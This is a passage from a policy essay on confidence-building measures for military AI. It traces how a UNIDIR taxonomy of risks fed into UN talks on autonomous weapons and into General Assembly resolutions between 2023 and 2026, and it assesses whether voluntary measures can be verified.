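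Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, looks instead to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans the worst. She recommends that states negotiating over military AI also start from risks, and that they invest in an oversight body. The Act seems a doubtful model for rival states, since it is binding law among countries that share courts and institutions, and it does not cover AI made exclusively for military purposes. An oversight body also resembles the new institutions that UNIDIR's delegates liked least. Romansky concedes that a body offering expertise is more likely in the short term than one that conducts audits, and suggests that UNIDIR could help convene it.

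### Whether voluntary measures work

The main objection to all these proposals is that states keep voluntary promises unevenly, and other states may be unable to tell. The patchy declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are the best evidence, and the UNIDIR specialists Puscas consulted warned that even completed forms can mislead. A government may report no major changes while its biotechnology industry advances rapidly, or file information that conflicts with what is publicly known about its laboratories. The forms can also fall behind the science. Puscas gives no figures, so the extent of the problem is unclear. It would probably be worse for AI, because the technology changes quickly and a government may not know what its own companies are building.

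The main reply is that long practice creates an expectation of compliance, according to the same specialists. Their example, reporting on nuclear activities, only partly supports this, because binding safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency require much of that reporting. Horowitz and Scharre note that CBMs on the border between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but that both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had agreed, which probably reduced deaths. A measure can therefore be useful even when it fails to keep the peace, though India and China had formal agreements, not just voluntary declarations.

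Romansky argues that CBMs for AI can work without verification if they focus on behaviour and communication. Others treat them as a step towards something stronger, and Puscas wrote in the framing paper that they cannot replace arms control treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for such treaties on AI and points to CBMs as another tool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration in which the United States and China each promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Such a promise would be hard to rely on because a government that broke it could deny responsibility.

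An expectation of compliance takes time to form and depends on other states noticing lapses. In 2013, the UN expert group on outer space proposed asking, for each measure, who could confirm that a state has carried it out, and how. Anyone can confirm that a government has published an AI strategy or its testing practices, but not that its army follows them. Advance notice of a deployment is easier to check, because the other side can compare the notice with what it sees at the border. Such measures therefore have the best chance of becoming habits that states expect of one another, but UNIDIR did not ask its delegates to score them.

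## What UN discussions took up

UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) sets out a ten-step road map for governing military AI. Among other CBMs, it suggests that states give one another advance notice of certain exercises and deployments involving AI, a kind of measure that UNIDIR had left out of its survey. It also suggests that states create a mechanism for reporting accidents and near misses. Puscas was one of the six authors, and the road map cites her 2023 report several times.

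Direct uses like this are few, and the ones that can be traced come from UNIDIR itself. Much of what diplomats have said about military AI since 2023 resembles Puscas's work, but this is weak evidence of her influence because she compiled her taxonomy from a literature that others had also read. States have also taken some decisions that match her suggestions, usually for reasons with no visible connection to her work.

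### How UNIDIR used the taxonomy

UNIDIR called a workshop in May 2024 for diplomats to work with Puscas's ideas. According to Puscas, the taxonomy provided a basis for discussing CBMs with the delegates. They had also received a working paper that divided CBMs into measures to take and measures to avoid. At least one participant thought this division could be useful for AI because it had worked in other fields.

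In the road map, Persi Paoli and colleagues cite the 2023 report on failures that emerge only when AI components interact inside larger systems, on adversaries' machines reacting to each other too fast for commanders to intervene, and on the destabilising effects of an arms race. They also refer readers to it for more on cyberattacks against AI systems. Their classification is close to Puscas's. They separate technological challenges, including cyberattacks and operators' errors, from security challenges such as escalation and proliferation, and add a third group for law, policy and ethics.

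The road map improves on the 2024 list of measures in some respects. Besides notifications and incident reports, it covers operator training, which the list neglected. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend that military personnel practise with AI systems under realistic conditions, including adversary interference, and learn how a system performed in tests and what it can and cannot do. They address this advice to individual governments but suggest that militaries share the lessons in talks with each other. They also want regional bodies, such as the African Union, to develop CBMs suited to local conditions.

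The road map's reference list leaves out Puscas's 2024 report, which is odd, since she helped write both. The omission matters because the first of the road map's ten steps is a new UN process on military AI, and delegates in the 2024 report's survey gave new bodies the lowest ratings. Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that existing bodies each examine a narrow field, such as cybersecurity or autonomous weapons, and that malicious actors could exploit the gaps. This is reasonable, and a single forum for all military AI might even reduce the duplication that delegates feared. The road map also proposes training to help more states take part. Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledge that states disagree about how to proceed, but without the survey, readers can't see that delegates doubted new bodies in particular.

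In the annual report for 2023, issued as a General Assembly document (United Nations, 2024), UNIDIR's director wrote that the institute had broadened its work on AI beyond weapons and would focus on CBMs in 2024. The director also wrote that the chair of the group on autonomous weapons and several experts had acknowledged the help of UNIDIR's AI studies. The report does not identify those studies or mention Puscas's taxonomy by name.

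Another UNIDIR product, the online Cyber Policy Portal, received much clearer recognition that year. A UN working group on cybersecurity recognised it as a global CBM, and the General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. Puscas's taxonomy came out only in October 2023, so it could hardly have earned such recognition by the end of the year, but it does not seem to have received similar recognition since.

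### CBMs in the talks on autonomous weapons

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had CBMs on its timetable for 6–10 March 2023, seven months before Puscas's report, and again in March 2024. But Puscas found that states had not discussed at any length what CBMs for AI would contain or who would take part. She intended her project to move them on to these questions.

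States that want different results from the group all support confidence-building measures (CBMs). Pakistan argued in March 2023 that CBMs get their meaning from binding rules, which they complement but do not replace. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had insisted in 2022 that CBMs should not substitute for a treaty, as had ten delegations that proposed a new protocol on autonomous weapons. A Russian paper of July 2022 referred simply to the role of CBMs in regional and global security. Türkiye wanted to proceed step by step and give CBMs priority to create better conditions for progress.

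The United Kingdom argued that a binding instrument "cannot adequately fulfil the requirement" for reducing risks and building confidence. It added that CBMs do not rule out a treaty, and that states would still need CBMs to implement a treaty if they ever agreed on one.

Britain and Pakistan both allow for CBMs alongside a treaty, but they differ on how useful CBMs are without one. The Incidents at Sea agreement gives the British view some support, since neither navy had to limit its fleet first. Pakistan's concern is also reasonable, because a government that opposes a treaty can point to voluntary measures as proof that it is already doing something.

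Puscas observes that what states say about confidence-building measures tends to follow their position on a treaty. In her survey, the code of conduct for autonomous weapons received only moderate ratings. She suggests that some states may like the idea in principle but fear that promoting it would weaken their case for a treaty. If so, the ratings partly reflect negotiating tactics, and the code might rate higher once the treaty question is settled.

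That question has dominated the talks since. In September 2025, 42 states called for negotiations based on the group's draft, known as the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), which campaigns for a treaty. A General Assembly resolution that autumn urged members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates broad support for action.

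The group's mandate ran until 2026, and in November the convention's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding instrument, but they agreed only to more talks. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia watered down the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be binding. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) notes that the conference adopted a final declaration and approved estimated costs for 2027, but the conference's public report does not make clear whether treaty negotiations will begin.

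An agreement without binding commitments allows for CBMs, but it does not show that states settled on any. It may make CBMs harder to agree on, because treaty supporters now have more reason to suspect that voluntary measures will replace a treaty.

### Military AI in the General Assembly

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe it as the first UN resolution on AI in the military context. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. It also wanted these discussions to complement those of the Group of Governmental Experts on such weapons, according to the text in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*.

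Puscas had looked beyond autonomous weapons a year earlier, but the road map, which she co-wrote, credits other initiatives with widening the debate. It cites a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in 2023 and 2024. The two governments also helped to fund UNIDIR's work on AI, so their diplomats may well have known her report. It could have had some influence, but the summits explain the resolution well enough without it.

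Thirty-one states and the European Union replied to Secretary-General Guterres by 11 April 2025. The states included China, Russia and India, but not the United States. Guterres summarised the replies that June in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The states' concerns cover all six kinds of risk in Puscas's taxonomy. They include systems that malfunction or depart from their design, cyberattacks and data poisoning, automation bias, miscalculation, unintended escalation, and the spread of AI capabilities to armed groups.

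The close match between these concerns and Puscas's taxonomy is weak evidence that her report influenced states. The summary attributes the concerns to states and cites no research for them. Diplomats had raised several of them before October 2023, as Russia and the State of Palestine did in the GGE on LAWS. The replies also raise matters that her taxonomy was not designed to cover, such as legal responsibility for wrongful acts and AI's energy use.

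UNIDIR may have influenced the replies indirectly. *AI in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) offered states background information and suggested readings to help them write their replies, drawing partly on the institute's research. UNIDIR also submitted Persi Paoli and colleagues' road map to the Secretary-General. However, showing that Puscas's report shaped a particular state's reply would require a citation or at least an idea that is distinctively hers. Concern about escalation is too common to be evidence of her influence.

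The replies included two points that bear on questions Puscas had left open. Several states suggested that AI could help monitor compliance with arms control agreements. This might make verification easier, but it would not by itself let anyone inspect a rival's software. Some also noted that certain nuclear states have committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is close to the limits on high-risk uses that delegates in 2024 had expected to do the most good.

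Later in 2025 Guterres told the Security Council that states needed "greater transparency, confidence building and cooperation" to reduce the risks of military AI, according to a United Nations transcript. He added that his report had recommended a dedicated and inclusive process on the subject. Both points fit UNIDIR's advice. But his 2018 disarmament agenda had already described CBMs as a possible basis for binding measures, and his *New Agenda for Peace* had praised them in July 2023, three months before Puscas's report.

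The Netherlands and South Korea tabled a second resolution in autumn 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, they presented it as a response to the strong support for the first. The Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 80/58, which provided for a three-day exchange of views in 2026 and asked the UN's disarmament office to summarise the discussion. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but this time its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

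UN members discussed military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants feared unintended escalation, because AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for human judgment. They considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. The information exchanges would be transparency measures in Puscas's terms, and the pledge resembles her proposed limits on high-risk uses. Klare does not connect either with her work, and information exchanges long predate it.

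Participants reached no consensus on these options. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Most participants agreed that further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

States had still not created a UN expert group on CBMs for AI, the option that delegates in Puscas's report had rated lowest, and they do not appear to have created one in the autumn. An informal three-day meeting requires much less of governments than an expert group would. Choosing the meeting fits the delegates' reluctance to start new bodies, but it does not confirm the practical reasons Puscas suggested for that reluctance, since the United States objected to where the process might lead.

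Many delegations in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems regard taking part in talks as itself a confidence-building measure. The June meeting would also count by that standard, but it could do little to build confidence between the major powers because one of them did not attend. Russia and the United States both voted against a resolution that asked states only to talk, even though voluntary measures would seem to suit governments that reject binding rules.

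If the major powers want CBMs for AI, they may prefer to negotiate them directly, as Washington and Moscow did with the hotline. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Canadian research organisation Centre for International Governance Innovation, calls for CBMs between the United States and China. Such an agreement would cover two of the states most able to start a large war, but it would give no role to countries that do not develop AI.
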